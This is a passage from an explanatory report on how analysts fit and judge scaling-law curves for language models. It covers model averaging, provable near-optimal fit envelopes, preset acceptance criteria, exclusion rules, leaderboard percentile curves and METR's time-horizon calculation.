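The disagreement between the curves adds far more uncertainty than the random error within each of them.

The choice of curve can also change what a constant means. An analyst might drop the floor because the data do not clearly require it. If the true floor is 1.7 nats and the true exponent is 0.15, a power law fitted without a floor near a loss of 2.1 nats will have an exponent of about 0.03 (0.15 × 0.4/2.1). With many runs, the interval around that estimate could be very narrow and still be far from 0.15.

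Model averaging keeps all the candidates and gives each a weight. One common scheme makes a curve's weight proportional to e^(−Δ/2), where Δ is the gap between its AICc and the lowest one. With only two candidates, a curve whose AICc is 2 above the lowest gets 27% of the weight. As in the bootstrap example, the combined variance includes both the error within each curve and the spread between them, so it corrects much of the overconfidence.

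The analyst's choices can still affect the weights. With eight runs, counting the error variance as a fitted constant changes the odds between the line and the power law with a floor by a factor of e^((9.3 − 5.6)/2), or more than six. Near-duplicate curves also distort the average. In the earlier example with scores of 5% and 20%, the equally weighted geometric mean of the four answers is 5.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Dropping the probit curve, which closely resembles the logistic, raises it to 9.7 × 10²⁵.

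A weighted average includes only the curves that someone has proposed, and weights based on fit within the data range may not reflect accuracy beyond it. Weights based on errors for the largest held-out runs would be more relevant, though they are noisy when there are only a few such runs. The average can also mislead by itself. In the bootstrap example it is 46%, which neither curve predicts, so the analyst should show the separate forecasts as well.

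*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) uses a neural network trained on many simulated datasets to output a probability distribution for new points. The analyst gets a range of continuations for a curve instead of one best fit. The tests included 16 curves with double descent, in which error falls, rises and falls again as scale increases. The analyst still has discretion with this method, but uses it to choose which curves to simulate instead of which candidate curves to list.

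### All the fits that are nearly as good

Even when analysts agree on an equation, many sets of constants can fit the data almost equally well. In *Ambiguous Fits* (October 2026), Bruno Mlodozeniec and Spencer Frei map these near-optimal fits, which they define as all sets of constants whose fitting objective is within a stated tolerance of the lowest possible value. A standard search from a grid of starting points returns one such set, but does not show how close it is to the minimum or how different the others are.

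Their method, branch and bound, finds limits on the objective for whole regions of settings at once. It starts by rewriting the power law so that every constant pushes the prediction in the same direction. With one input, the law becomes

L = E + K·r^s, where K = A·C_min^(−γ), r = e^(−γ) and s = ln(C/C_min)

C_min is the smallest compute in the data, so s is never negative for a training run. Raising E, K or r therefore never lowers the predicted loss. If each constant is limited to a range, the prediction is lowest when they are all at the bottom of their ranges and highest when they are all at the top.

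Suppose a box of parameter settings has E between 1.6 and 1.7, K between 0.3 and 0.4, and an exponent between 0.1 and 0.2. For a run with ten times the smallest compute, the predictions range from 1.6 + 0.3 × 10^(−0.2) = 1.79 to 1.7 + 0.4 × 10^(−0.1) = 2.02. If the observed loss was 2.10, every setting in the box predicts a loss at least 0.08 nats too low. Combining these minimum errors over all the runs gives a lower bound on the objective for every setting in the box.

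The search then proceeds as follows.

1. It evaluates the objective at the corners of a box and records the best setting found so far.
2. It discards any box whose lower bound is worse than that setting.
3. It takes the remaining box with the smallest lower bound and cuts it in half along its widest side.
4. It stops when the best setting is within the chosen tolerance of the smallest lower bound that remains.

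At that point, no setting in the original search region can be better than the best one found by more than the tolerance. The procedure proves this, which a finer grid of starting points would not.

A second search finds the prediction envelope, the range of losses that near-optimal fits predict at a larger scale. To find the upper edge, the search starts with the boxes that have the highest possible prediction. It discards boxes that contain no near-optimal fit and splits those that are uncertain. When the leading box contains only near-optimal fits, within a small extra allowance, its highest prediction becomes the edge. The search for the lower edge works the same way but starts with the lowest possible predictions.

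Mlodozeniec and Frei first applied this to synthetic data, with ten losses between 10¹⁷ and 10²¹ FLOP and 2% noise. Two fits of a power law with a floor had objectives within 1% of the proven minimum and differed from each other by less than 0.12%. At 300 times the largest training compute, the amounts of compute they implied for the same loss differed by a factor of 74.6. Mlodozeniec and Frei designed the data to be ambiguous, so the result doesn't show how often gaps this large occur.

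The example also shows that the true value can lie outside an envelope if the fitted equation is wrong, because any envelope covers the fits of only one equation. The data came from two power laws joined at 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, with exponents of about 0.47 and 0.33 and no floor. The fitted equation represented the change in slope as the approach to a floor. At 3 × 10²³ FLOP, the envelope runs from 0.120 to 0.239, while the formula that generated the data gives about 0.045.

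They then fitted the two-variable law, with its five constants, to four real training ladders: the Chinchilla runs, Meta's Llama 3 runs, the Apple ladder from Krajewski's group, and Delphi. Each ladder had between 81 and 149 runs. The standard procedure, with 3,125 starting points, ended with an objective 2% to 180% above the minimum. More starting points usually helped, but on the Llama 3 data a grid of 32 did better than the grid of 3,125.

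For each ladder, they next searched among fits at least as good as the standard one for those that gave the highest and lowest predictions at 300 times the largest training compute. Depending on the ladder, these two fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute they implied for the same loss. An analyst who judges only by the objective has no reason to prefer the standard fit to either extreme.

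These factors reflect both poor optimisation and true ambiguity. If the standard search stops well above the minimum, many mediocre fits count as "at least as good", and the band widens. A better search would set a stricter threshold and exclude some of them. However, the researchers looked for the extreme fits with a local search, which may have missed some, so the full band at the same threshold is at least as wide as the one they found. The range of 14 to 146 is good evidence that the usual procedure leaves forecasts poorly determined, but it does not measure how much uncertainty would remain after a perfect search.

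The researchers could find a provably good fit for the five-constant law, but proving the envelope at the tight tolerances that the real ladders require would have taken more computation than they had available. For an equation with three constants, each edge of the synthetic envelope took less than a minute per compute value. In the worst case, halving the tolerance multiplies the work by 8 for three constants and by 32 for five. All the guarantees also hold only within the search region that the analyst declares.

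The analyst also has to choose the tolerance, and 1% is strict for a small dataset. For a least-squares fit with normal errors, a rough 95% interval for a prediction covers the predictions of all fits whose residual sum of squares is at most e^(3.84/n) times the minimum. That limit is about 47% above the minimum with ten runs and 4% with 100. The Huber objective needs its own calculation, but the comparison suggests that noise alone would allow a wider band than the one in the synthetic example. Mlodozeniec and Frei treat each loss as fixed and leave the effect of random seeds to future work, so their envelope is not a confidence interval and an analyst should not assign it a probability.

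The two-exponent search by Czech and colleagues avoids part of the optimisation problem. Mlodozeniec and Frei object that it works for squared errors in the loss but not for the usual Huber objective on the logarithm of the loss. They say the Huber objective extrapolates better in their experience, but give no figures. The two-exponent search solves the problem of the optimiser stopping early, but it returns a single fit, so it doesn't show whether other curves fit about equally well.

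### Choosing the next run

If the existing runs don't show which curve is better, the analyst can train another model where the curves' predictions differ most. *Spend Less, Fit Better* (2026) turns this into a procedure. After each run, the procedure picks the experiment within the budget that it estimates would most reduce the forecast's uncertainty relative to the experiment's cost. On a range of scaling-law tasks, it generally did better than random or conventional choices, and it often came close to the accuracy of fitting the full dataset while using a small fraction of the training budget.

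A small run can distinguish between two curves better than a large one. In the noise-free example with eight runs, the straight line and the true curve differ by 0.07 nats at 10²³ FLOP, ten times the largest budget. They differ by 0.11 nats at 3.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, a tenth of the smallest budget, and a run there uses about 300,000 times less compute. But very small models are the most sensitive to poor tuning and to a long warmup, and either fault can bend the curve. A small run is therefore a good test only if the team has tuned it as carefully as the others.

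The procedure in *Spend Less, Fit Better* is also less reliable when performance changes abruptly at a scale beyond the early runs and the chosen equation cannot describe the change. All the candidate curves may then give similar but wrong predictions for the next run.

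## What should count as an acceptable fit?

One curve will always come out best in a comparison, even when all of them are wrong. Suppose scores jump halfway along the range and an analyst fits a line and a parabola. One of them will have the lower AICc (a measure of misfit with a penalty for extra constants), but neither will describe the jump. An adequate curve therefore has to meet a standard that doesn't depend on the other candidates, and the natural one is the noise between training runs. If repeated runs of one model typically differ by 0.01 nats, a good curve should miss the observed losses by about that much, and in no consistent direction.

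An acceptance criterion is a numerical test that a fit must pass before the analyst uses it. Without one, she decides whether the fit is good enough after seeing what it predicts.

### Why a high R² proves little

R² compares a curve's residual sum of squares, RSS, with the total variation in the data, TSS:

R² = 1 − RSS/TSS

TSS is the sum of squared distances between the observations and their average. When loss falls steadily over a wide range of compute, TSS is large, and almost any falling curve explains most of it. In the earlier example with eight noise-free runs, a straight line explained 97% of the variation but predicted a loss below the floor.

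R² also depends on the range of the data, even when the fitted curve is correct. If the analyst fits the true curve in that example and the losses have random errors of 0.01 nats, R² is about 99% over the full range, from 3.2 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP. With eight runs between 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP and errors of the same size, R² is about 72%, because loss changes much less over that range.

*An evaluation of R2 as an inadequate measure for nonlinear models*, a study of curve fitting in pharmacology and biochemistry, found in simulations that R² rarely changed by more than the third or fourth decimal place, even for highly inferior models. The study recommends AIC, AICc or BIC instead. These are better for ranking curves, but they don't show whether the top-ranked curve is adequate.

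*Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) measured how closely six Pythia language models agreed with people about which sentences sound unacceptable. The correlation rose from 0.52 at 160 million parameters to 0.78 at 12 billion. The paper fitted a power law with three constants to these six points and reported an exponent of 0.092 and an adjusted R² of 0.993. But a rising power law with a positive exponent gets steeper when plotted against the logarithm of model size, while the published correlations flatten. With the exponent fixed at 0.092, the best curve through those correlations explains only 91% of the variation. A curve that levels off, with an exponent of about −0.4, explains 99.7%. The reported exponent and R² therefore can't both describe the published correlations, but a reader who saw only the R² would have had no reason to check.

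### What other checks add

Residuals from a correct curve should change sign roughly at random. A straight line through the six Pythia correlations has an R² of 0.94, but the line is too high for the smallest model, too low for the next three and too high for the two largest. Fitting a straight line to data that flatten produces this pattern.

In *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026) used residuals to reject a standard law. They trained thousands of language models on simulated hardware that randomly dropped parts of the calculations, and fitted Hoffmann's two-variable law separately for each fault rate. For the faulty hardware, the average residuals curved with model size, so they added a term for curvature. The remaining residuals were close to the variation between repeated runs, which is much stronger evidence of a good fit than a high R². However, they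 chose the new term after seeing the curved residuals and tested it on the same runs, so new runs would provide a fairer test.

A team can also improve a fit by changing how it trains the models. In the same study, more refined tuning methods slightly improved the large models but caused systematic deviations from typical scaling laws, so McCourt and colleagues used a simpler recipe. They argue that this is harmless because they compare fault rates and make no claims about absolute performance. That argument would not apply to a team forecasting absolute performance.

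Residuals can show a pattern even when the equation is right. *On Nonlinear Regression for Trends in Split-Belt Treadmill Training*, which fits curves to how people adapt their walking, points out that the random variation may have a more complex structure than the analyst assumed. In a training ladder, this could happen if neighbouring runs share some of their training text.

Parameter precision shows whether the data determine the number the analyst wants to report. Even the largest models in McCourt's study had losses far above the floor, so the team could not estimate the floor and fixed it at 1.55. Fixing it at 1.85 changed the main exponent for model size but had little effect on the other constants. The limit on precision should apply to whatever the analyst reports. For example, the constant B in the Chinchilla refit was very uncertain, but the equation still predicted losses accurately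 within the range of the data.

Getting the same result from different starting values is evidence that the search has converged. Comparing such results would probably have exposed the early stopping in Hoffmann's fit, because unfinished searches tend to end in different places. But agreement is not evidence that the equation is right, since a search can also converge when the equation is wrong.

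Leaving out a size tests whether the curve can predict it. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) studies sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into a dictionary of simpler features. The researchers fitted a law to three smaller dictionaries and used it to predict results for one with 128,000 features. A fit to smaller dictionaries with enough training did not capture how the largest one behaved. The curve did better on other layers and models, with typical errors of at most 0.0009 in the share of activity explained. But the researchers had refitted the curve's level each time, and all of these tests used one dictionary size, so they support the curve's shape but not its predictions for larger dictionaries.

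### Five criteria set in advance

Steven Feng and Michael Frank combined all of these checks in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (October 2026). They trained small language models, with 13.9 million or 91.6 million parameters, on two kinds of text: BabyView, transcripts of recordings from young children's daily lives, and TinyDialogues, synthetic conversations suited to a two-year-old. They used eight training set sizes, doubling from 25,000 to 3.2 million words. At each size, they drew three samples of text and trained models with three random seeds on each.

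They then fitted a power law with a floor, using the number of training words instead of compute and calling the exponent β. They gave more weight to sizes at which loss varied less between the three samples. They added the scaling analysis to the project later, but recorded its rules before examining the results. A fit had to meet all five criteria.

| Criterion | Numerical limits |
|---|---|
| Plausible, precise and stable exponent | β between 0.05 and 1.5; its interval inside 0.01 to 2.0, with a half-width of at most half of β; estimates from different starting values within 0.001 of each other |
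| Comparison with other curves | AICc at least 2 lower than for a straight line in log data, and at most 2 higher than for a parabola in log data |
| Close fit without patterns | Weighted R² of at least 0.98; no standardised residual larger than 2.5; at most 4 residuals in a row with the same sign |
| Prediction of left-out sizes | At least 7 of 8 sizes within two standard deviations; average absolute error at most 1.1 times that of the parabola |
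| Agreement between samples | Separate fits to the three samples give finite exponents that are not at the edge of the allowed range and are consistent with the interval from the pooled data |

No core fit passed, for either kind of text or either model size. For the smaller model on BabyView, R² was 0.965, which would count as an excellent fit in many papers but was below the required 0.98. The power law's AICc was 71.9, which was 13.4 points worse than the straight line's 58.5, but the rule required it to be at least 2 points better. In representative tests that left out one size at a time, no more than two of the eight sizes fell within two standard deviations.

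The penalty for the power law's extra constant accounts for at most 9.3 points of this gap, so the fitted power law must also have matched the data less closely than the line did. This is odd, because a power law with an exponent near zero and a very low floor is almost a straight line in log data, and an unrestricted search should therefore do about as well as the line. Probably either the search stopped too early or limits on the constants ruled out the better fit. Such limits can be sensible, since a negative floor has no physical meaning.

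Feng and Frank conclude only that a single standard power law did not adequately summarise these curves for these models and this fitting procedure. They do not reject power-law scaling in general or propose the straight line as the true law.

Their training recipe is one reason for this caution. They used the same learning rate, regularisation (settings that discourage a model from memorising its training text) and 20 passes over the data at every size. They compared this recipe with seven alternatives at five of the eight sizes, for both kinds of text and both models, and it was not the best in any of the 20 cases. The recipe with the strongest regularisation and 40 passes was best in 14. The fitted curve therefore combines the effect of more data with that of a recipe that may suit some sizes better than others. In the work on Kaplan's law, this kind of uneven tuning changed the slope.

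Refitting the power law to the tuned models would not settle the question, because five sizes are too few for the AICc test. The power law's AICc penalty would be 20 points larger than the straight line's, even if the analyst did not count the error variance as a parameter.

### How often would a true law fail?

Strict limits also reject correct curves, and the rule for left-out sizes shows how often this can happen. Suppose the power law is true and each left-out point has a 95% chance of falling within two standard errors of the prediction. The chance that at least seven of the eight points do so is

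0.95⁸ + 8 × 0.05 × 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.94

A true law would then fail about 6% of the time, assuming the analyst knows the standard error. If she estimates it from three samples, the estimate will often be much too small by chance. The error divided by its estimated standard error then follows a t distribution with 2 degrees of freedom, and the chance of a point falling within two standard errors drops to 2/√6, or about 82%. A true law would then fail the rule about 45% of the time.

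This simplified illustration assumes that the eight results are independent and ignores error in the fitted curve. In Feng and Frank's study, the larger training sets contain the smaller ones, so errors at neighbouring sizes are probably related. Error in the curve would make a true law fail more often, especially at the smallest and largest sizes, where the prediction is an extrapolation.

Feng and Frank set the band at two standard deviations, not two standard errors. If they mean the standard deviation among the three samples, the band around an average of three is √3 times as wide as it would be with standard errors, and a true law would pass about 89% of the time under the same assumptions. An analyst who sets such a rule in advance should therefore write out the formula for the band.

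However, a harsh rule probably doesn't explain their result. If each of the eight sizes had an 82% chance of falling inside the band, two or fewer would do so less than once in a thousand tries. Correlated errors would make this less rare, but the fit also clearly missed the limits for R² and AICc.

Some of the other limits are also demanding with only eight sizes:

- If the standard errors are known, all eight residuals of a true law stay below 2.5 about 90% of the time. If each comes from three samples, this falls to 33%.
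- Eight random signs include a run of five or more about 16% of the time. The rate is lower for residuals from a fitted curve, because fitting makes the signs alternate more.
- To beat the straight line by 2 points of AICc, the power law must have a residual sum of squares at least 61% lower, or 76% lower if the analyst counts the error variance. A true power law will fail if the data do not yet show it levelling off.

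The table contains about a dozen limits. If a true law had a 95% chance of meeting each of 12 limits, and the chances were independent, it would meet them all only 54% of the time. In practice the limits overlap, so a true law would fail less often than this suggests.

Wrong curves can also pass some of these tests. In the example with eight noise-free runs, the residuals of the straight line are positive for the two smallest runs, negative for the next four and positive for the two largest. The pattern is obvious, but the longest streak of same-sign residuals is four, which the rule allows. The "7 of 8" rule also accepts a curve that misses only the largest size, even though that size matters most for extrapolation. An analyst who wants to forecast should require the curve to predict the largest size, however well it predicts the others.

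Before training any models, the analyst can measure how often her criteria would reject a true law or accept a wrong one. She simulates results from the proposed law, with realistic noise and the planned number of samples, applies every criterion and counts how often the law passes. Then she does the same with a curve that would give a seriously different forecast. If the criteria reject the proposed law half the time or usually accept the wrong curve, she can adjust the limits or plan more runs before seeing any real results.

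### What happens after a failed fit

A criterion limits discretion only if the analyst has also decided what to do when a fit fails. Otherwise she can drop a run, change the recipe or relax a limit until the fit passes. She may still explore such changes, but she should report the original failure and how many alternatives she tried.

One option is to report the failure and give no exponent, threshold or forecast. This suits an analyst who is testing whether a particular law holds, as Feng and Frank were in this part of their study. It is less helpful to someone who needs a number to plan a training run.

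The analyst can also fall back on another curve she named in advance, but that curve needs its own test of adequacy. In Feng and Frank's example, the straight line had a much lower AICc than the power law, but that does not show that the line predicts left-out sizes well. If the fallback fails too, the analyst needs another rule, and the simplest is to stop fitting.

Finally, she can publish the measurements and draw only conclusions that don't need a curve. Feng and Frank did this when they compared their neural models with a simple model that counts short word sequences. On BabyView, the larger neural model predicted worse than the simple model at 800,000 words and better at 1.6 million, so no equation is needed to show that the crossing lies between those sizes. The result still depends on the training recipe, because tuning moved the crossing to between 400,000 and 800,000 words.

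Results that look like raw data may also rely on a fit. McCourt and colleagues plot their data without the curvature term and still find curvature, which is useful evidence that the curvature doesn't come from that term alone. But they first subtracted the part of the loss that their law attributes to limited training data, so the plot still depends on other parts of the fitted law.

### How exclusions change a summary

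Dropping badly fitted tasks, which is tempting when a study fits hundreds of them, biases the summary if the fit is bad for a reason connected to the result. Lourie's group judged 18 of 46 tasks to be predictable. Suppose forecasts are off by 2 points on those tasks and by 10 points on the other 28. A report that covers only the predictable tasks would give an average error of 2 points, while the average for all 46 is 6.9 points.

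Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) clearly document an exclusion rule in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*. They studied how well language models convey concepts to one another in words, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. For each of 1,347 concepts, they plotted a score against the general capability of up to 14 models and fitted a straight line and a logistic curve. They classed a concept as levelling off if the logistic curve had the lower AICc. Otherwise, they classed it as rising if the rank correlation between score and capability was at least 0.35. They excluded the 77 concepts that met neither condition as "noisy".

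Of the remaining 1,270 concepts, 884 were still rising, 321 levelled off without a clear shortfall from a reference score, and 65 (5.1%) levelled off below it. But the exclusion rule also tends to remove concepts on which stronger models do no better than weaker ones, since a flat curve has a rank correlation near zero. If all 77 excluded concepts were of this kind, the share of all 1,347 concepts that stalled below the reference or never improved could be as high as 10.5%.

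Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that their cut-off of 0.35 has no external justification, and they report what happens when it changes. At 0.25, 23 of the excluded concepts would count as rising. At 0.46, a value that a curve with no trend exceeds about one time in twenty, 44 more concepts would be classed as noisy. Raising the cut-off to 0.65 would class 226 more as noisy, and the exclusions would cover 22% of all concepts. Because they published the rule, the count and these alternatives, readers can work out how much the exclusions might matter.

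Some of the concepts that the researchers kept also had inadequate fits. When they refitted each curve without its most capable model and predicted that model's score, the prediction fell within two standard errors for only 42% of the concepts. The median error was 9% of the true score, and the predictions were too high for 72% of the concepts. This test is strict because the two-standard-error band covers the measurement error in the missing score but not the uncertainty in the curve. If the researchers had excluded every concept that failed it, they would have lost more than half of the concepts, and the summary would have described only those that happen to follow simple curves.

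## How far do analyst choices move trends estimated from released models?

Only a few companies can afford to train a ladder of models at the frontier, and they rarely publish one, so most public forecasts rely on released models. These models are trained with different recipes, and the analyst's choices about how to compare them can change the trend before she fits a curve.

### Choices that a training ladder avoids

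When developers don't publish training details, the analyst can leave their models out instead of guessing the compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* uses the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of benchmark scores for open models. An independent reproduction, summarised in *Executive summary*, found the parameter and token counts needed to estimate compute as 6ND in 3,663 of the 4,576 entries. Both analyses drop the remaining fifth. If developers who withhold token counts also train their models differently, dropping those models biases the curve.

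Most released models have also gone through post-training, meaning any training after the main run, such as instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. *Prescriptive Scaling* assigns each post-trained model the compute of its base model, so a base model and all its variants share one position on the horizontal axis. Any improvement from extra post-training compute therefore appears as better results from the same compute.

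The analyst must also decide which models count as the frontier. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, used 15 of the 28 models with available scores because those 15 had been labelled state of the art. The scores came from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do without human help. METR does not test every notable model, and it cautions on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, against treating the page as a complete record of the most capable ones. Including unreleased models can also change the estimated trend. According to Globaia's summary of a November 2026 METR report on progress at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, METR's estimate of the trend on a benchmark index was higher than Anthropic's published figure, mainly because METR included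 newer unreleased models.

When developers keep compute secret, many analysts put release dates on the horizontal axis instead. The slope then combines growth in compute with improvements in how developers use it. Suppose a score rises by b points for each tenfold increase in effective compute, meaning compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training method. Its slope against time is

b × (log₁₀ of yearly compute growth + log₁₀ of yearly efficiency growth)

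If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, the slope is b × (0.60 + 0.48), or 1.08b points a year. If compute stopped growing, progress would slow by more than half, and a plot of scores against release dates would not show the slowdown in advance.

### Estimating what a well-made model can score

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) fits one law to models with different recipes. It reduces the benchmark scores of about 100 public models to a few underlying ability factors. Each model family gets its own line relating ability to the logarithm of compute, so a family with a more efficient recipe can have higher ability at the same compute. A sigmoid shared by all families then converts ability into the score on a given task. In the newer data used in *Prescriptive Scaling*, three such factors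 account for about 95% of the variation in scores, but only the strongest clearly rises with compute.

*Prescriptive Scaling* estimates how high the best post-trained models score at each level of compute, instead of fitting a line to each model family. It covers roughly 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026 and fits a sigmoid to the 98th percentile of scores on each of six benchmarks.

To fit a percentile curve, the analyst penalises errors above and below it differently, using what statisticians call the pinball objective. With a target of 98%, a model that scores one point above the curve adds 0.98 to the penalty, while a model one point below adds 0.02. The total penalty is smallest when about 2% of models lie above the curve. The analyst could instead fit the highest score at each level of compute, but that score tends to rise as people test more models, even if the models are no better, and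 a single odd model can set it. For example, one variant of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B scored 83% on a set of hard reasoning tasks, while the next best model built on the same base scored 36%. The variant has "Benchmaxx" in its name, which suggests that its makers optimised it for benchmarks.

The choice of percentile has a large effect on the fitted score, as the table shows for the 98th percentile and the median at 10²⁴ FLOP. The figures come from *At 10²⁴ FLOPs, the estimated 0.98-quantile boundary reaches 0.539 accuracy*, a page of the reproduction, which matched all six published values to within 0.0005.

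| Benchmark | Skill tested | 98th percentile | Median | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | Competition mathematics | 54% | 21% | 33 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 83% | 54% | 29 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge | 56% | 41% | 15 |
| BBH | Hard reasoning tasks | 70% | 55% | 15 |
| MUSR | Reasoning in several steps | 53% | 42% | 11 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | 31% | 11 |

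Both columns are valid for different purposes. A developer with a strong post-training team would plan with the higher number, and someone predicting the score of an ordinary release would use the median. A statement that 10²⁴ FLOP "gives" 54% on MATH Level 5 is hard to interpret without the percentile. Even switching from the 98th percentile to the 90th changes at least one of the six scores by 10 points.

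Minor settings also matter. The software can't easily minimise an objective with a sharp corner, so *Prescriptive Scaling* rounds the corner off. With the published amount of rounding, a model 5 points below the curve still counts as about 8% of a model above it. These partial counts push the curve up, so only about 0.6% of models lie above it instead of the target 2%. *Capability boundaries are estimated via smoothed pinball-loss quantile regression*, another page of the reproduction, reports that a much sharper corner moves the fitted scores by up to 3.8 points, and a much rounder one by up to 30.

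The original study tested this setting and a penalty on steep slopes, and found that within a sensible range neither had much effect on how well the curves predicted later models. The fitted scores could still shift by a few points. The reproduction also found that the paper's formula adds the penalty to the sum of the errors, while the code adds it to their average. With 3,663 models, this makes the penalty 3,663 times stronger than the formula implies, so a reader who used the formula would not reproduce the published slopes. On BBH, the fitted slope is 0.37 with the penalty and 1.76 without it, though removing the penalty changes no score at 10²⁴ FLOP by more than 2.4 points.

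### Testing the curves on later models

*Prescriptive Scaling* tests whether the curves stay accurate over time. It divides the leaderboard into four periods between mid-2022 and March 2025, fits each curve to one period, and tests it on the next, using only levels of compute that both periods cover. The test therefore covers prediction over a few months but not extrapolation to more compute.

Calibration error is the average gap between the intended 98% and the share of later models that lie below the curve. It was 2.2 percentage points for the sigmoid, 2.4 for a more flexible curve called a spline, 2.8 for a separate constant in each compute range and 3.6 for a single constant that ignored compute. The sigmoid's lead over the spline is too small to show that it is the better choice. According to *Post-training capability boundaries are modeled as sigmoid functions of log10(FLOPs)*, a different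 choice of spline would change the spline's error by more than that lead.

An error of 2.2 points is weak evidence of a good fit, because a curve drawn far above every model would have 100% of them below it and miss the 98% target by only 2 points. The pinball objective penalises such a curve. On later models, this objective was 21% lower for the sigmoid than for the constant, which is better evidence that compute helps to predict the score.

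On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MUSR, the older curves held in the next period, though they were slightly too high, with 0.4% to 0.8% of later models above them. On MATH Level 5, 4.8% of later models were above the older curve, and too many were above it in all three tests. IFEval had too many above the curve in the first test, slightly too many in the second and too few in the third, so *Unlike the stable boundaries for BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro, and MUSR* treats the drift on IFEval as less certain. In the reproduction, assigning models to periods at random shrank the difference between the two groups of benchmarks from 3.9 points to 0.9, so the order of release matters. The cause could be better post-training, a change in which model families people submitted, or leaked test questions.

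For a drifting benchmark, the result depends on the dates of the models included. The figure of 54% on MATH Level 5 comes from leaderboard models up to March 2025. *Prescriptive Scaling* also fitted an equation with model size and release date to the leaderboard and newer models together. For a model with 13 billion parameters, this equation gives a 98th-percentile score of 3% at the start of the data and 94% at the end. Training such a model on about 13 trillion tokens would take 10²⁴ FLOP. The 54% and 94% estimates come from different equations, and small models now train on more text than they used to, so the gap between them isn't purely an effect of time, but it is far larger than any that the choice between a sigmoid and a spline could produce.

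### How METR calculates a time horizon

The most widely cited trend against release dates is METR's time horizon. METR gives AI models about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest over 20 hours. For most tasks, METR pays skilled people to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For others, it relies on estimates. Each AI model tries each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

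p = 1/(1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the predicted chance of success and t is the time the task takes a person. The fitted constant h is the 50% time horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. The other constant, β, controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The fit maximises

Σ w·[S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p)]

where S is the share of attempts that succeeded on a task. The weight w is one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in the same family, so that a large group of similar tasks does not dominate. Rearranging the curve gives the horizon for any success rate:

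t_p = h·(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is h·(1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope of the logistic fit against log task length. If h is 12 hours, the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours when β is 0.6 and 3 hours when β is 1.

Two constants can't describe the top, middle and bottom of the curve separately. In notes on the method, one of its authors at METR points out that improving on very hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon, because the new successes flatten the whole curve.

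The curve also doesn't account for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. A curve fitted to such a mixture falls more slowly with task length than a curve for tasks of average difficulty. Suppose β is 0.6 for the mixture and 1.5 for average tasks, with a 50% horizon of 12 hours in both cases. The 80% horizon is then 1.2 hours for a randomly chosen task and 4.8 hours for an average one, so an 80% horizon is ambiguous unless the analyst specifies which is meant.

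### What happens when METR changes its own analysis

In March 2026, METR published a study of how much its results depend on analyst choices. It focused on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest 50% horizon. Few tasks are long enough to challenge this model, so its curve depends more on assumptions than earlier models' curves do.

The study followed the discovery that METR's code had mistakenly included a penalty on β², which made every curve too flat. A flatter curve can lengthen the 50% horizon. For example, if a model succeeds on 80% of tasks that take 1.2 hours, its curve falls to 50% at 8.7 hours when β is 0.7 and at about 12 hours when β is 0.6. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier models.

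Easy tasks distort the curve in the same direction. A failure adds 6.9 (−ln 0.001) to the misfit if the curve predicted a 99.9% chance of success, but only 2.3 if it predicted 90%. A few careless failures on short tasks therefore flatten the fitted curve. METR tested this by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. This strictly improved the model's record, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled.

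METR then tried other ways to fit the curve. Some allowed for occasional failures on easy tasks, while others used a differently shaped curve, minimised squared errors, or imposed no equation. For Opus 4.6, estimates from reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. Most other models were less affected.

In cross-validation, METR left out one family of tasks at a time and predicted the results. A simpler logistic curve, with the same β for every AI model, predicted best on both error measures. It gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes, 30% below the standard figure. With a shared β, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so a separate 80% trend would add no information. However, cross-validation can only use task lengths in METR's collection, so it provides little evidence about longer tasks.

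About 15% of the tasks are public, and a developer could have trained on them, deliberately or by accident. Leaving them out changed most models' 50% horizons by 5–10%, but cut Opus 4.6's from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five long machine learning tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are real. If they are, a handful of tasks can add nearly five hours to a model's horizon.

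Task lengths are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of estimates made without a completed attempt fall within a factor of 4. The longest recorded times are therefore likely to be overestimates, which raises the horizons of the strongest models. Capping every task at 8 hours lowered recent 50% horizons by 10–15%.

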